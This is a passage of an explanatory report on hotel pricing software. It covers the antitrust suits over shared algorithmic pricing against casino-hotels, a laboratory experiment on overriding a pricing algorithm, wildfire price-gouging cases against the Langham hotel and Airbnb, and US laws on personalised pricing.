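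On 11 December 2025, the full Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider the ruling, Law360 reported. The Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026, ending the guests' appeals. Its refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing the reasoning.

### The Atlantic City case

A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the Atlantic City suit on 30 September 2024, largely following the reasoning of the trial court in Nevada. It found no agreement among the hotels because they had started using the software at different times over 14 years, the guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data, and each hotel had kept the final say over its prices.

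On appeal, the hotels argued that several businesses may separately choose the same service, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*. The argument is serious because hotels also share booking sites, accounting programs and linen suppliers, and most of these common choices involve no conspiracy. The long gap between the first and last adoption of the software also makes it harder to imagine that everybody agreed at once. The hotels cited the *Gibson* ruling to the Third Circuit as a decision on "nearly identical" claims, according to Briseño's *NJ Casinos Say 9th Circ. Ruling Backs Axing Price-Fixing Suit* (2025).

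The Third Circuit was not persuaded. It gave much less weight to when each hotel first subscribed than to what the hotels allegedly did during the period covered by the suit, when all of them used Rainmaker, supplied it with private data and left most pricing to it. A hotel can join a price-fixing arrangement years after it starts, or buy a harmless product years before anyone misuses it.

The Third Circuit also disagreed with the lower court about the data. The guests had alleged that each hotel's recommendations drew on its competitors' private information, and the judges did not require them to explain how the algorithm combined that information. Outsiders cannot describe how proprietary software works before they can examine it. Discovery may still show that Rainmaker kept each hotel's data separate, which would badly damage the guests' case.

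Several plus factors supported the inference of an agreement. The guests alleged that the hotels had suffered years of financial hardship, knew that their competitors used Rainmaker, and had opportunities to conspire at industry events. They also alleged that Cendyn gave presentations encouraging hotels to use the software to avoid "price wars" and a "race to the bottom". The presentations may be the most telling of these allegations, because a hotel cannot end a price war alone. Conferences are common in many industries, and a hotel may learn from a sales brochure which software its neighbour uses.

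The court said that using algorithms to compete is not inherently wrong. It distinguished Rainmaker, as the guests describe it, from identical spreadsheets or pricing formulas that businesses use independently. *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit* (Santoni, 2026) reported on 5 October that the hotels had failed to get the ruling reconsidered. The ruling sends the suit back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence to support their allegations.

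### What the power to override proves

The two appeals courts asked different questions about the hotels' power to reject price recommendations. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the software licences restrained the hotels. The hotels' right to reject every recommendation strongly suggests that they did not, because a contract does little to restrain a hotel's prices if the hotel is still free to choose them. According to Paul, Weiss, the judges acknowledged in a footnote that the hotels could still have agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations, but the guests had given up that hub-and-spoke claim.

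The Third Circuit asked whether the hotels had made such an agreement, and the right to reject a price is much weaker evidence on that question. Two hotel owners who agree over dinner to charge 200 dollars have made an agreement, even though both can still charge 180 the next morning. The court held that prices are fixed once competitors agree on them, whether or not everybody always keeps to the agreement.

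The Third Circuit said that such a claim may well fail if the alleged conspirators routinely depart from the recommended prices. The Atlantic City hotels allegedly departed from only about one in ten. Arnold & Porter quotes further allegations that hotels could use a special override only in times of "need and extreme circumstances" and that the system scored each hotel on how often it overrode prices and forecasts. The judges thought that these obstacles to overriding, together with the high adherence rate, supported an inference of agreement.

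The 90 percent figure would prove little by itself. The managers of the nine European hotels also mostly copied the recommendation when they changed a price, even though no neighbouring hotel used the same company's system.

Scoring overrides can also have an innocent purpose, such as giving managers the feedback that Koupriouchina recommended. But Cendyn could pressure a hotel by using the same score to complain about low prices. Discovery could reveal who saw the scores, what happened to a hotel with a poor one, and whether managers who wanted to cut a rate gave up because of the extra steps.

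Morgan Lewis advises companies to make their own final pricing decisions and to consider how best to document their reasons. This is hard for a hotel that accepts hundreds of prices a day. If someone approves them all with one click, the record shows their approval but not whether they considered the prices. A short note on why the hotel accepted a large increase would be better evidence of human judgement, as long as it recorded someone's actual reasoning.

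### Whether the rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about how much the two courts' rulings conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) describes a split between the courts in a nearly identical case, while Arnold & Porter considers the rulings largely reconcilable. The second reading fits the details better. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had plausibly conspired with one another, and it said that shared confidential data might have changed its analysis. The Atlantic City guests claimed that the hotels had conspired with one another and alleged that they had shared confidential data, both of which were missing in *Gibson*.

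The hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used the same product, but the rulings leave their guests in different positions. *Gibson* ended before discovery, so it did not show Las Vegas guests whether Rainmaker pooled confidential data, while Atlantic City guests may be able to find out. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see the disagreement between the rulings as a possible route to Supreme Court review.

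Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that suits tend to survive if the plaintiffs allege that competitors gave the software company sensitive private data and that the company pooled it to recommend prices. Courts tend to dismiss claims of a horizontal agreement that lack this allegation. A hotel can apply this test by asking its supplier what data the recommendations draw on.

Pooled data is an imperfect sign of collusion, however, because an agreement among five hotels to follow a program's recommendations would be illegal even if the program used only public rates. In its *Amicus Brief*, the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, urged the courts to apply the established law on collusion whether competitors act directly or through software. Its argument is sound about the agreement itself, but agreements are hard to prove. Shared private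 data helps prove one because a hotel has little reason to let a rival benefit from its occupancy figures unless it expects something in return.

### An experiment with a price-raising algorithm

The plaintiffs assume that people who can override an algorithm may still charge the high prices it recommends. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, with 300 participants in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. They found that frequent overrides can lower prices considerably.

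Each participant ran an imaginary firm that sold the same product as one rival. In every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 computerised customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less. Firms with equal prices shared the customers. After each round, the match had a 95 percent chance of continuing, so nobody knew when it would end. Participants played five matches and changed opponents at random between them.

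Two firms that both charge 4 earn 120 points each per round. If one drops to 3, it takes all the customers and earns 180 points, while the other earns nothing. The researchers' algorithm had learned from simulated play to keep prices at 4. It responded to undercutting by charging 1, and it returned to 4 after a round in which both firms had charged 1. A participant who undercut it by charging 3 and then charged 1 earned 180 and then 30 points, or 210 over two rounds, which was less than the 240 from staying at 4.

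The researchers divided participants into three groups of 100. The first group set all prices themselves. Members of the second could let the algorithm set their prices for a whole match, without being able to intervene. Members of the third could ask for its recommendations and override any of them. Everyone practised against the algorithm first, and the second and third groups also saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment.

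On average, 82 percent of people chose to use the algorithm when they could override it, compared with 53 percent when they could not. The table shows the average market price, which is the lower of the two firms' prices.

| Group | First match | Fifth match |
|---|---|---|
| People set all prices | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| People could delegate fully | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| People could use recommendations and override them | 2.1 | 2.2 |

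Full delegation raised prices in the first match, but by the fifth match prices were lower than in the group without an algorithm. When both firms delegated, the price stayed at 4 throughout, but after the first match both delegated in only about a quarter of the pairs. In about half, only one person delegated, and many of those who kept control repeatedly undercut the algorithm. In 44 of 127 such pairs, the person who kept control alternated between undercutting the algorithm and charging 1. This strategy earns an average of 105 points a round, less than the 120 available from cooperating, but it leaves the opponent with only 15. The researchers think these participants wanted to beat their opponents more than they wanted to maximise their own earnings. Being undercut discouraged people from delegating again.

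Prices were lowest in the group that could override the algorithm, although both firms used it in 62 to 72 percent of that group's pairs. When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, participants followed it between 50 and 79 percent of the time, depending on the match. Those who charged less went 2.2 lower on average. When it recommended 1 as a punishment, between 32 and 43 percent charged more. This prolonged the low prices, because the algorithm kept recommending 1 until both firms had charged it in the same round. These recommendations lasted almost two rounds on average, when one would have been enough.

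Human control thus lowered prices partly by accident. Some participants undercut to win customers, while others unintentionally kept the algorithm from returning to a high price. But human judgement did not guarantee low prices, since the participants without an algorithm learned to keep prices up and finished with the highest average.

The experiment cannot show whether the casino-hotels colluded. Its participants could reject a recommendation without special permission or damage to a score, and they did so far more often than the Atlantic City hotels allegedly did. The algorithm also had no confidential information from a competitor. Normann and colleagues cite field research on German petrol stations, which found significantly higher margins when both stations in a two-station market used pricing algorithms, but margins similar to those under human pricing when only one did. The laboratory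 result suggests that an algorithm capable of collusion may not achieve it once people can interfere.

### Pressure to follow a price

US states have begun to regulate shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to pricing tools that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such a tool in a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends. The ban on coercion matters more to a hotel manager because it affects whether she can refuse a price in practice. A supplier that threatened to cancel the contract of any hotel with too many overrides would be an obvious target. A monthly score is a harder case, and courts would have to decide whether it puts enough pressure on a hotel to count as coercion.

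A booking site's search rankings can also discourage a hotel from choosing a particular price. A lawsuit from October 2026 alleges that Expedia penalises hotels in its search results if they offer lower prices elsewhere. Suppose a hotel lists a room at 150 dollars on Expedia and sells it for 135 on its own website. If its listing then drops from the first page to the fourth, the manager may raise the website price to win back the lost bookings, although nobody has told her what to charge. The claim against Expedia, like those against the casino-hotels, has not been proven.

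## Room prices during the Los Angeles fires and other emergencies

In an emergency, one hotel's pricing software can produce an unlawful price without the agreement between hotels that the guests suing the casino-hotels have to prove. After wildfires broke out around Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, the owner of a luxury hotel in Pasadena settled a lawsuit over such prices. The city of Los Angeles is also suing Airbnb, the home-rental platform, over price increases at about 2,600 properties.

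### Why the software raises prices

A revenue management system tracks how fast bookings arrive, how many rooms are left and what competitors charge. When an evacuation order sends thousands of families looking for a room, bookings speed up and nearby hotels fill, much as they would if a famous singer had announced a concert. None of the usual inputs records why people want a room, so the system responds to both events in the same way.

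Guests can end up paying more even if no rate changes. In the earlier example of Littlewood's rule, a hotel with 100 rooms expected to sell 40 at the full rate of 160 euros, and it offered 63 at a discount rate of 100 euros. If the forecast jumps to 90 full-rate guests with the same uncertainty, the hotel reserves 87 rooms for them and offers only 13 at the discount. Most evacuees then pay 160 euros. Airlines work similarly. An Air New Zealand spokesperson told Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation, that fares move up through their range as a flight fills.

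Software could look for abrupt changes in demand, but *How COVID-19 changed things and what we did about it* (Yeoman, 2022) describes the methods airlines use for this as "often quite rudimentary". Even a good detector would show only that demand had changed, and someone would still have to find out whether the cause was a fire or a concert.

### The first hours after an evacuation order

Suppose a hotel charges 200 dollars for a room on a January evening, and its system changes prices every hour without approval. The times and prices below are invented, but each step follows from how these systems work.

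| Time | What happens | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | The authorities order an evacuation | A duty manager who sees the news could hold all rates within minutes, if her log-in allows it |
| 6:40 pm | Thirty bookings arrive instead of the usual three | A clerk could report the surge, but may take it for good news |
| 7:00 pm | The system raises the rate to 260 dollars and sends it to booking sites | Nobody, unless the system asks for approval and someone is there to give it |
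| 8:00 pm | Competitors sell out, and the rate rises to 340 dollars | A revenue manager could reset it from home, perhaps half an hour after someone reaches her |
| 9:00 pm | The governor declares an emergency | Software with a legal cap could apply it at once; otherwise a person has to hear the news and enter a limit |
| Next morning | Guests who paid 340 dollars check out | An accountant could refund them, but not the family that saw the price and slept in the car |

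Changing the rate takes a few minutes at any point in the evening. Most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and finding someone with permission to fix it.

### California's 10 percent limit

During a declared emergency, California forbids hotels to charge more than 10 percent above the regular rates they advertised just before it. The limit applies as soon as the president, the governor or a city or county executive declares an emergency, according to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*, so hotels get no grace period for updating their software. In a letter to the state's hotel association, the California Attorney General (2017) wrote that the law applies anywhere in the state where the emergency increases demand, which means hotels far from a fire can also violate it.

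The law also covers goods and services such as food, petrol, building materials, repairs and rented homes. For hotels, Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017) makes exceptions for higher labour and supply costs, regularly scheduled seasonal rates and rates already agreed by contract. The hotel must prove that an exception applies. It may pass on its cleaners' overtime pay, for example, but high demand is not an exception. Violators face up to a year in jail, fines of up to 10,000 dollars, civil penalties of up to 2,500 dollars per violation, and compulsory refunds, according to *Price Gouging* from the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office.

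Ten days after the fires began, the state had sent more than 200 warning letters to hotels and landlords accused of overcharging, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues More Than 200 Warning Letters on Price Gouging* (2025). By 18 February it had sent more than 700. These totals combine hotels with landlords and count accusations, so they cannot show how many hotels broke the law or how many did so through software.

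People also raised prices themselves. One couple who had lost their home in the Eaton fire applied to rent a house, then learned that the price had risen by 38 percent, which the estate agent called a "misunderstanding". O'Keefe's *Price Gouging Prosecution Results in Fines and Probation* reports that the agent received 12 months' probation for false advertising in July 2026 and had to pay $20,000 to a disaster relief fund. Blueground, a company that rents out furnished homes, agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.2 million and refund its tenants. Daily Journal's *Blueground to pay $1.2 million, refund tenants in LA wildfire rent-gouging settlement* reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing but must follow compliance measures for future emergencies for five years.

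### The Langham hotel in Pasadena

The best evidence about software comes from the Langham Huntington, a 379-room hotel in Pasadena. Los Angeles County sued its owner, Langham Hotels Pacific Corporation, for exceeding the 10 percent limit, and the company settled in July 2026 without admitting liability. It will pay $300,000 in penalties and $20,000 in investigation costs, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office (*Langham to Pay $320,000 to the LA County District Attorney's Office*, 2026). It must also refund guests at least $216,795.

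The Los Angeles Times' *Luxury hotel accused of price gouging during L.A. wildfire will pay* (2026) quotes the judgment that both sides agreed to. According to the judgment, the company had an automated pricing system, but "a cap on price increases was not immediately implemented", so guests paid more than the law allowed. Hotel management also blamed the system in ABC7's *Owner of Pasadena's Langham hotel to pay $320K* (2026), saying it had "temporarily generated a limited number of unintended rates".

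These accounts establish that the hotel had automated pricing and no cap at the start. The software presumably raised rates because evacuees were booking, but neither account explains how it calculated the rates or whether anyone approved them. The company also had an interest in describing the rates as unintended.

"Temporarily" is also a generous description, since the refunds calculated so far cover 7 January to 6 April 2025, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper. Some of those guests may have booked a spring stay in the first days of the fires. Otherwise, the hotel's managers had weeks to notice the prices, while the state was publicly warning hotels about the problem. Software may explain the prices on the first night, but it is a weak excuse for prices still being too high in March.

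Guests initially paid for the error, and the settlement came 18 months after the fires. Management told ABC7 that everyone affected has now received a refund and that the hotel gave more than 1,100 free room nights to emergency workers and displaced residents. People who saw an unlawful price and went elsewhere get nothing from the settlement.

The company is responsible for the prices whether a person or a program set them. It must change "any automated, algorithmic or other pricing systems" so that they do not unlawfully raise prices in a declared emergency. World Journal adds that the company must report to the county on its compliance after a year.

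### The suit against Airbnb

One company owned the Langham and ran its pricing. On Airbnb, hosts own or manage the homes, and Airbnb offers them an optional tool, Smart Pricing, that adjusts prices to demand. A host who turns it on delegates pricing to the tool, which could change her price even if she had fled the fire and not looked at her listing for a week.

The city filed its suit in July 2025. Claims Journal's *Los Angeles Sues Airbnb for Alleged Price Gouging Following Wildfires* (2025) reports the city's allegation that at least 2,000 properties, and possibly more than 3,000, rose in price by more than 10 percent between 7 and 17 January, before Airbnb disabled Smart Pricing in Los Angeles and Ventura counties. The city's more recent figure is at least 2,600. The city is seeking refunds for guests, a court order against further violations and civil penalties.

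Airbnb disputes the allegations. It says it told hosts about the 10 percent limit and that the state's attorney general praised it for doing so, according to the Daily Journal's *LA says Airbnb didn't do enough to halt price-gouging* (2025). At a June 2026 hearing, Airbnb's lawyer argued that no case law requires the company to "police" prices that hosts set using an optional tool, according to Varona's *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit* (2026). The city contends that Airbnb sets the price whenever Smart Pricing is on.

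The city attorney announced on 30 June 2026 that the court had refused to dismiss the suit. The judge ruled that even if the hosts set the prices, the city had described a violation, because Airbnb allegedly advertised the unlawful prices and charged guests for the rentals (Stempel, *Airbnb must face Los Angeles lawsuit alleging price gouging during 2025 wildfires*). That reasoning could matter to any booking site that displays prices and collects payment. The city still has to prove its allegations.

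It is unknown how much of the increase came from software. The city's announcements give no figure for how many of the 2,600 properties used Smart Pricing, and any host could have raised prices manually, even with the tool disabled.

### Air fares after the Christchurch attack

News coverage of the fares to Christchurch in March 2019 shows in more detail how long people took to intervene. A gunman attacked two mosques there on Friday 15 March. The fare of about 534 US dollars that Mohammed and Denizci Guillet mention comes from an editorial published that year.

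Local reporting confirms the high fare but casts doubt on the comparison with normal fares. On the Saturday, a return trip from Auckland cost 747 to 787 New Zealand dollars (then about 510 to 540 US dollars), according to the Otago Daily Times' *Air NZ backdown*. RNZ's *Minister presses Air NZ over cost of Christchurch fares* (2019) gives a similar maximum of 800 New Zealand dollars, also for a return trip. The usual fares of 89 to 102 US dollars look like one-way prices, since they convert to roughly 130 to 149 New Zealand dollars. If so, the fare rose about threefold, although the figures suggest a rise of more than fivefold. A regular traveller on the route quoted by the Otago Daily Times also put the price at three times the normal level.

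Since Friday, the airline's staff had offered free travel to the immediate families of the dead and discounts to other relatives and friends, and had taken close to 100 such bookings. But public fares kept rising. When Guled Mire, a spokesperson for the refugee community, complained on Twitter, the airline first replied that fares had increased because few seats were left, then announced lower fares within the hour. The finance minister also pressed the airline, which is majority state-owned, to offer compassionate fares. The airline then capped one-way fares at 139 New Zealand dollars and refunded the difference to people who had booked since three o'clock on Friday.

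The airline could evidently change its fares within an hour, but about a day passed before it did. The first person to reply repeated the pricing system's logic, so involving a person was not enough until that person, or someone above them, asked whether the price was right.

### Should prices rise in an emergency?

A serious argument for letting prices rise is that it keeps rooms available for people who need them at short notice. An airline spokesperson told NZ Herald, in a story about holiday fares, that if fares stayed at the average price, seats would sell out fast and leave none for people who have to travel at the last minute. The same could happen in a hotel. If rooms cost 200 dollars, a family may take two, and a tourist has little reason to cut his holiday short. If the price rises to 400, the family squeezes into one room and the tourist goes home, which frees two rooms for people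 who arrive at midnight. Higher prices may also lead a homeowner to let a spare flat, or a hotel to call in staff and open a closed floor.

How much people will pay for a room depends on their money as well as their need. Someone with a sister two hours away may pay $500 to avoid the drive, outbidding a family with nowhere to go and $250 to spend. A price cap does not guarantee the family a room either, because the richer guest may book first. Allocating rooms by need requires someone to ask why people are travelling, as Air New Zealand did in a limited way with its compassionate fares.

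The argument that higher prices increase the supply of rooms is weak on the first night of an emergency because new hotel rooms can't be built that quickly, although a homeowner may be able to list a flat within days. California's exception for higher costs also lets a hotel recover what it spends on extra staff. So the case for a strict price limit is strongest in the first days and weakens as new rooms become available. Los Angeles County kept its protections for hotel guests until 29 March 2026, almost 15 months after the fires began, and by then the limit may have discouraged some owners from offering rooms.

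### A cap, a freeze or a duty manager

A legal cap coded into the system works at any hour and costs little once built, but it is harder to build than a simple limit on each price change. The software has to store the rates advertised just before the emergency declaration and compare every later price with them. If it only limited each change to 10 percent, three increases of 8 percent could still raise a 200-dollar rate to about 252 dollars. The system also needs the hotel's location and the date the protections end. Cal OES's *Price Gouging*, a page from the state's emergency office, lists different end dates for different counties and emergencies.

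Automatically freezing prices when officials declare an emergency is simpler, since the software only has to stop raising them. It should still allow reductions, and it must keep discounts available, because guests who lose a discount pay more even if the rate is unchanged. The main weakness is that prices may rise before the declaration. In the example above, the rate had already reached 340 dollars when the governor acted, so a freeze would preserve the surge. A system applying the legal cap could also get this wrong by taking 340 dollars as its starting point and allowing 374. The law refers to "regular rates", and a hotel would have trouble defending a one-hour-old rate as regular.

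A duty manager can act before officials declare an emergency. She can recognize that demand is rising because of a fire rather than a concert, bring the rate back to 200 dollars and offer a lower one to a family that cannot pay it. But she has to notice the problem while a queue forms at her desk, and she needs a working log-in. A manager who looks at prices once a week, as one at the nine European hotels mostly did, would be far too late. The extra revenue may also tempt the duty manager, as it apparently tempted the estate agent.

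A hotel's duty manager should be able to use a single control to return all rates to that morning's level and hold them there, without anyone else's permission. When officials declare an emergency, the software should automatically apply the legal cap, using rates from before the surge. The manager should be free to charge less than the cap, but charging more should require a second person's approval and written proof of the higher costs, which the hotel would need in court anyway.

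## Prices set from a guest's personal data

Surge prices like those during the Los Angeles fires are normally the same for everyone who searches at a given moment. Software can also use data about the person searching, so that two people see the same room at different prices or in different places on the list. Researchers have documented discounts for members and phone users, and booking sites that list expensive hotels first. There is far less evidence that hotels charge a particular guest more because of what they know about her.

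### One room, four practices

Suppose a hotel lists a room for a Friday in May at 200 dollars.

| Practice | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | The room costs 200 dollars on Monday and 230 on Wednesday, whoever looks | Demand, the date and competitors' prices |
| Segment discount | Anyone who logs in as a member pays 180 dollars | Belonging to a group, often one that is free to join |
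| Personalised pricing | At noon on Monday, one guest sees 225 dollars because she has searched for this hotel four times, while another sees 200 | Data about the individual guest |
| Steering | Both guests see 200 dollars, but one finds the room at the top of the list and the other finds it on page three, below cheaper hotels | The order of the search results |

People disagree about what counts as personalised pricing. Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) uses the critics' term, "surveillance pricing", for prices based on personal data, whether they apply to individuals or to groups. The practice is almost everywhere in the hotel business if member rates are included, but there is very little of it otherwise.

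The hotel manager's control also varies by practice. She can set a member discount in advance and knows what it is. If software picks a price for each visitor while the page loads, she can only set limits for the software. When a booking site orders its listings, she may have no say in the order.

### An audit of travel sites in 2014

In spring 2014, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues tested ten general retailers and six travel sites for their paper *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*. Such testing is difficult because two people can see different prices for reasons unrelated to their personal data, such as a room selling out between their searches or two data centres being out of sync.

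To test hotel prices, the researchers recruited 100 people in the United States, who ran 20 searches on each of five booking sites in their own browsers. Each time, the researchers' server simultaneously ran the same search twice from the same internet address, but without cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser. Any difference in prices between the server's two searches had to be noise. If participants' prices differed from those in one of the server's searches more often than the server's two searches differed from each other, the excess suggested personalisation.

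Most sites showed few price differences, but several travel sites showed more than noise could explain. In one case, both blank searches returned a hotel price of $565, while the participant saw $633. On the sites with notable differences, participants saw higher prices on average than the blank searches returned. The researchers could not determine the cause, though they found that participants' browsers and operating systems did not explain the differences. All the searches passed through Boston, so the test could not detect pricing by location.

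The researchers then created artificial users that differed in one feature at a time.

| Site | Trigger | Effect on hotel results |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | About 5 percent of hotels had different prices, on average 12 dollars lower, marked "Members Only" |
| Travelocity | Using the Safari browser on an Apple mobile device | About 5 percent of hotels were some 15 dollars cheaper, with nothing to tell the user |
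| Expedia and Hotels.com | Random assignment to one of three groups by cookie | Some groups saw more expensive hotels near the top, at unchanged prices |
| Priceline | Earlier clicks on, or reservations of, cheap rooms | Hotels appeared in a different order, unrelated to price |

Every hotel price change that the researchers could tie to a feature of the user was a discount. To test whether booking history affected prices, they had some accounts reserve rooms averaging $329 a night and others reserve rooms averaging $108. Priceline then charged both groups the same prices.

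Expedia's steering came from extensive experiments, which the company confirmed it ran on its users. It assigned them to groups at random, so nobody landed in an expensive group because of their income or habits. Orbitz had earlier come closer to profiling rich customers. It ranked expensive hotels higher for people using Apple computers in some locations, and stopped after a month.

The audit's findings may no longer hold, because sites can change their methods at any time. The audit could detect only personalisation that its tests triggered, so finding none on a site did not show that the site treated everyone alike.

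### What hotels are known to do now

Discounts by device have continued since the audit. The British consumer group Which? found a cheaper mobile-only price on 15 of 50 Booking.com listings in an undated spot check, reported in *Avoid this one expensive mistake when booking a hotel*. It saved 270 pounds on an apartment in Amsterdam by switching to a phone. Booking.com told phone users about the discount, but people on a laptop had no way of knowing about it.

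Evidence on location is weaker. EPIC, an American privacy group, cites a difference of around 500 dollars for the same hotel room, depending on where the consumer was. Separating the effect of location from noise takes a duplicate search like those in the 2014 audit. Bay Area Consumers' Checkbook compared booking channels, and ABC7 News' *Hotel deals harder to find* reports that booking sites mostly listed the same rates. This is little evidence of whether two guests would see the same price on the same site.

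Officials have begun asking hotels directly how they use personal data to set prices. In January 2026, California's attorney general announced inquiry letters to grocers, hotels and retailers with a large online presence, according to King & Spalding's *California Attorney General Launches "Surveillance Pricing" Investigation Targeting Grocers, Hotels, and Retailers* (2026). The letters ask what personal information companies use to set prices, what they tell customers and which pricing experiments they have run, as JD Supra's *California's Newest Surveillance Pricing Probe* describes. In March, the US House Oversight Committee demanded documents from companies including Expedia and Booking Holdings, the owner of Booking.com (*Comer Investigates Use of Artificial Intelligence to Set Prices for Consumers*, 2026). By September, the committee had written in a letter that several of the companies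 it had approached own patents on technology that tracks consumers' behaviour. A patent does not show that anyone uses the technology, and the one example in the letter's footnote concerns Uber.

In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered eight sellers of pricing services to hand over information about their practices, Fortune (2024) reported. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported the study but thought it was too early to release the staff's first observations. After he became chair, he closed the public comment period more than two months early, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC releases initial findings on surveillance pricing study*. Alston & Bird notes that the expected full report has yet to appear. Even that report would mainly describe what these companies can do for their clients, and a hotel may buy such a service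 without using all of it. The American airline Delta had to explain this difference to senators in 2025 after it adopted AI pricing. It said it had never used or tested individual fares based on personal data and did not plan to, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

The documented practices in hotel booking are discounts for members and phone users, and reordered search results. None of these audits and inquiries has yet identified a hotel that raised a guest's price because of a profile of her. The belief that hotels do this rests on existing services and patents and on unexplained price differences. Grocery pricing is better documented. Consumer Reports (2026) found that the delivery company Instacart used software to group customers and charge them different prices for the same products.

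### The clerk and the walk-in guest

Hotels charged guests different prices long before they had software. When somebody arrives late at night without a reservation, the clerk may consider the person's suit and luggage and the rain outside, and quote 180 dollars. An hour later, she may quote 120 to a student who looks ready to leave. At its best, this discretion lets a tired person with little money take an empty room.

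The clerk can also charge someone more because of an accent or skin colour, perhaps without noticing. Software may produce the same result without receiving either fact, by using a substitute such as a postcode. The Consumer Federation of America gives the example of higher prices for test preparation in areas where most residents are Asian. Whether clerks or software are more biased in hotels is an open question, since Hannak and colleagues did not test for race or nationality. But the software's errors affect more people than one clerk's prejudice, because a single faulty pattern can affect every search.

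The software is easier to audit than a clerk, at least for someone with access to its records. A company can run the same search for a thousand invented guests and change only the postcode. A clerk's reasons leave no record, so the hotel would have to send pairs of matched visitors to the desk and compare the quotes. Without access to the records, auditing the software is harder, as the unexplained 633-dollar room shows.

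A guest can contest a clerk's price more easily than an online one. She can say it is too much and mention the cheaper hotel across the street, and the clerk can reconsider. An online guest doesn't know there is anything to dispute. She can try another device or call the hotel, but the clerk who answers may be unable to explain or change the rate.

### Who gains from personal discounts

Orbitz objected when a draft of the 2014 audit called such pricing "anti-consumer", and the objection had some merit. Few people mind student discounts, and personalized offers can help a guest who cannot afford the normal rate.

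Suppose a hotel has two empty rooms, each costing 30 dollars to clean and service. A consultant would pay up to 250 dollars for a room, and a pensioner up to 120. If both must be charged the same price, the hotel does best by charging 250 dollars. It then earns 220 dollars from the consultant, and the pensioner doesn't book. If the hotel instead offers the pensioner a personal price of 120 dollars, it earns 310 dollars in total, and she gets a room while the consultant still pays 250.

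Now suppose the consultant would pay only 220 dollars and the pensioner 130. The best single price is 130, because both guests would book and bring in 200 dollars after costs, while a price of 220 would bring in 190 from the consultant alone. Personal prices would raise his bill by 90 dollars and save her nothing. Whether personal prices help price-sensitive guests depends on the single price the hotel would otherwise charge, which a guest offered a "discount" cannot see.

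Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of wealth. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) mentions estimates of whether a consumer is likely to compare prices. A discount based on such an estimate could go to a rich bargain hunter, while someone hurrying to a relative in hospital pays the full rate. The phone discounts have a similar flaw because less tech-savvy customers are more likely to miss them, as Which? points out.

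### New York's notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. It covers prices that an algorithm sets using personal data, meaning data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) requires a business that shows a New York consumer such a price to state next to it, "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

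The act exempts insurers and many financial institutions, and taxis and ride services may use location to calculate a fare from distance and time, but there is no exemption for hotels. The act also exempts a price offered to someone with an existing subscription if it is lower than the price in the subscription agreement. A free loyalty club does not fit this exemption well, because its members have usually not agreed on a room price. It is therefore unclear whether a hotel that takes 10 percent off for members needs the notice, and courts may have to decide. The act does not appear to cover steering, since a booking site can reorder a list without setting a price. It also does not appear to cover a clerk who judges what to charge a walk-in guest without using an algorithm.

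Opponents challenged the act in a federal court in New York, arguing that the compulsory notice violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The state held off enforcement in the meantime. The court upheld the act because the notice was "plainly factual", according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*.

### The FTC's proposal and the new state laws

On 19 August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that asks businesses for more detail than New York does. If a price depends on consumers' personal data and they reasonably expect that it does not, the business should tell them that it does, on what basis, and what types of data it uses, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). The FTC accepts that it has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, and relies on its existing authority over unfair and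 deceptive practices.

A false explanation of a price could also be deceptive. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) describes the FTC's example of a customer who believes she has received a loyalty discount when the price reflects her disposable income or web searches. A hotel's "member rate" may likewise be misleading if other data influenced it, even if the price itself is lawful. National Law Review's *Personalized Pricing Puts Data Practices and Disclosures Under the Microscope* advises companies to check telephone scripts as well as websites. For hotels, that would include what a reservations agent says when reading a personalised price from a screen.

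The public had until 25 September to comment, and the policy remains a proposal. In 2026, Connecticut and Maryland became the first states to ban certain forms of personalised pricing, according to Consumer Reports. Alston & Bird also lists New Jersey among the states that have legislated. At least 30 states considered bills this year, according to Scripps News' *FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing*. California's attorney general is relying on an existing privacy law, which bars businesses from using personal information in ways that consumers would not reasonably expect.

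### What a guest can do with a disclosure

Suppose a guest in Brooklyn sees a room at 225 dollars with New York's notice beside it. She knows that software used her data to set the price, so she may look elsewhere or try again from a friend's phone. But she can't learn from the notice which data mattered or what others would pay. The notice would be the same if her data had lowered the price to 180 dollars. The hotel complies with the act by showing the notice, however high the price.

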